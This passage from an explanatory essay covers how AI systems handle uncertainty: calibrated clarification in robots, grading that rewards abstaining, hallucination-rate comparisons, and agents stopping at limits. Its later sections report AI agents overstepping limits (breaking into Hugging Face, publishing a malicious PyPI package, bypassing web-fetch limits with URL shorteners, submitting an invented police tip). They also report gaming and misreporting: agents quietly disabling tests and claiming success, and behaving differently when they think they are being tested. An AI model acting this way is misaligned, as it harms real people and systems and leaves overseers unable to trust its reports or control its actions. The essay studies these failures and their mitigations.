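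Here are three invented cases with a threshold of 0.20, in which someone asks the robot for "the cup":

| What the person wants | Blue cup | Red cup | Glass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Brings the blue cup |
| Red cup | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Asks which cup |
| Red cup | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Brings the blue cup |

In the last case, the model is confident and wrong, so the robot does not ask. The guarantee limits how often this happens because, on average, the set of remaining actions will include the correct one in at least 90 per cent of new cases. If the person always answers correctly when asked, the robot chooses correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

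The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using the correct answers to the calibration cases, so if the model often gives the correct action a low probability in those cases, the threshold falls, more actions remain and the robot asks more often. Semantic entropy compares the model's answers only with one another, so it doesn't correct for consistent errors.

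The main condition is that new cases must resemble the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in a kitchen might meet tools in a workshop that the model regularly confuses. It might then discard the correct action in 40 per cent of these new cases because that action scores below the threshold. An adversary that chooses the cases can raise this rate further.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose the robot always keeps the correct action for requests about cups, which make up 80 per cent of the total, but only half the time for the other 20 per cent, which concern medicines. The overall figure is still 90 per cent, so developers who worry about medicines would need to calibrate for them separately.

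Errors accumulate over the steps of a task, so KnowNo calibrates on complete tasks, using the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step.

### Grading that makes it worthwhile to abstain

A model can also learn to decline questions on its own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests teach models to guess instead. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They list GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, among the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

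Some benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, and it may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which further increases the incentive to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For example:

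| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper gives the second penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Ideally, the penalty would reflect how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. Even an arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the instructions state it. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule because developers already try to do well on them.

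A model decides whether to answer from its own estimate of p, so it still gives wrong answers when it is overconfident. But the penalty depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model estimates p at 0.95 on questions where it is right only 60 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, its estimate implies an average gain of half a point per question, but it loses an average of three. If developers use this score as the reward, training strongly favours correcting the estimate. This works only on questions whose answers the grader knows, and the correction may not carry over to other kinds of question.

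Researchers have trained models with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses λ points, the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such methods. TruthRL uses λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

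A single threshold is a poor fit for a general assistant, which may suggest a film title in one conversation and check a drug dose in the next. The paper's method, RLEC, trains one model to follow different confidence targets. In the experiments, the model largely kept its general abilities.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests how often models guess with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60 per cent.

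The two GPT-6.2 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from the firm's October 2026 results:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | 4% |

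The differences are large, even allowing for the different effort settings, and have little to do with how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same questions, after Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on more than half of those it could not answer correctly. The low rates show that a leading model can decline most questions it would get wrong. But a low rate alone does not prove good judgment, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

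The firm's overall index now rewards abstaining. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent. How much this discourages guessing depends on the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Answering one of the declined questions would raise its index score by about 0.0037 points if the answer were right and lower it by 0.0125 if it were wrong. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 77 per cent chance of being right, which is similar to a stated threshold of 0.77.

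### How often a coding agent asks

An agent often lacks information that only the user has. MarketNews reports that Anthropic measured how often its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for such information in 500,000 interactive sessions. As tasks became more complex, Claude's requests for clarification increased faster than users' interruptions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, according to the software company Cosmic.

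Darwin AI reports that Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Another 21 per cent were to gather diagnostic information and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request. In many of these cases the user probably knows something that Claude does not, which is why deferring is valuable in the off-switch game.

These figures suggest that Claude detects some kinds of uncertainty, but they don't show how often it asks at the right moment. In CoinRun, for example, agents asked for help regularly, but mostly after they had passed the coin. About a third of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context, so Claude probably should have asked at some points where it did not. In a stronger test, experts would mark the points in each session where a question would have changed the outcome. The test would then measure whether Claude's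 questions fall at those points more often than the same number of questions placed at random.

### Stopping at a limit

An agent should stop and report when a task is impossible within the limits it has to respect. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in released products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

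That is a large improvement on one test, but it does not seem to extend to admitting ignorance, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra guesses so often on factual questions. A model can apparently learn to respect a boundary without learning to recognise when it does not know something.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on how it interprets a test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six models they examined made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

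Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A model may therefore stop at a warning when it thinks the test is about caution and continue past the same warning when it thinks the test is about finishing the task. A detector that looks only for warnings would not predict which it does.

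The decision can vary between runs of the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a test of three runs would have missed the problem about half the time, so resampling is as useful for testing an agent's conduct as for testing its answers.

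### Noticing a problem and going on

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents from another set of evaluations, in which Claude models gained access to real systems while mistaken about their environment. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

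A model that fully believed those instructions would have failed to notice the danger. But The Decoder reports that, in one incident, Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software packages, would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the year 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were not real. The model uploaded the package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

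The model's first judgment was right, and further reasoning made it worse. Unlike a chess engine's search, an agent's reasoning has no exact rules to correct it, and the agent can look for reasons to continue. Here, the verdict changed from "not okay" to acceptable, which was a visible sign of volatility. A monitor reading the reasoning could have passed the decision to a person at that point.

The false belief was not the only cause. Anthropic reports that when it edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. But in some of the incidents, the models tried to stop.

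Agents also override their own objections in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of overstating success. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

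In that session, a better uncertainty estimate would not have helped, because the agent already had information about the missing test. The user was unaware of it, but a program that compared the list of tests before and after the session could have alerted them without relying on the agent's report.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal.

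Claude may have submitted the form without realising that someone would read it, because it took the website for part of a test. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one submission was an invented tip to the police. The use of URL shorteners is harder to explain as a failure to notice, because Claude had to run into the limit before it could get around it. However, it may have treated the limit as a technical fault rather than an instruction to stop.

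A volatility test would probably have missed the workarounds in either case. Claude could be confident, correctly, that a shortened address would get past the limit. The estimate of success was reliable, but it didn't account for whether Claude was allowed to proceed. Asking a person would have settled that, provided that something prompted Claude to ask.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This prevents harm to real websites during those tests whether or not the model recognises a limit. But it does not teach the model to stop, and it makes the tests less like Claude's work for users, which often requires the live web.
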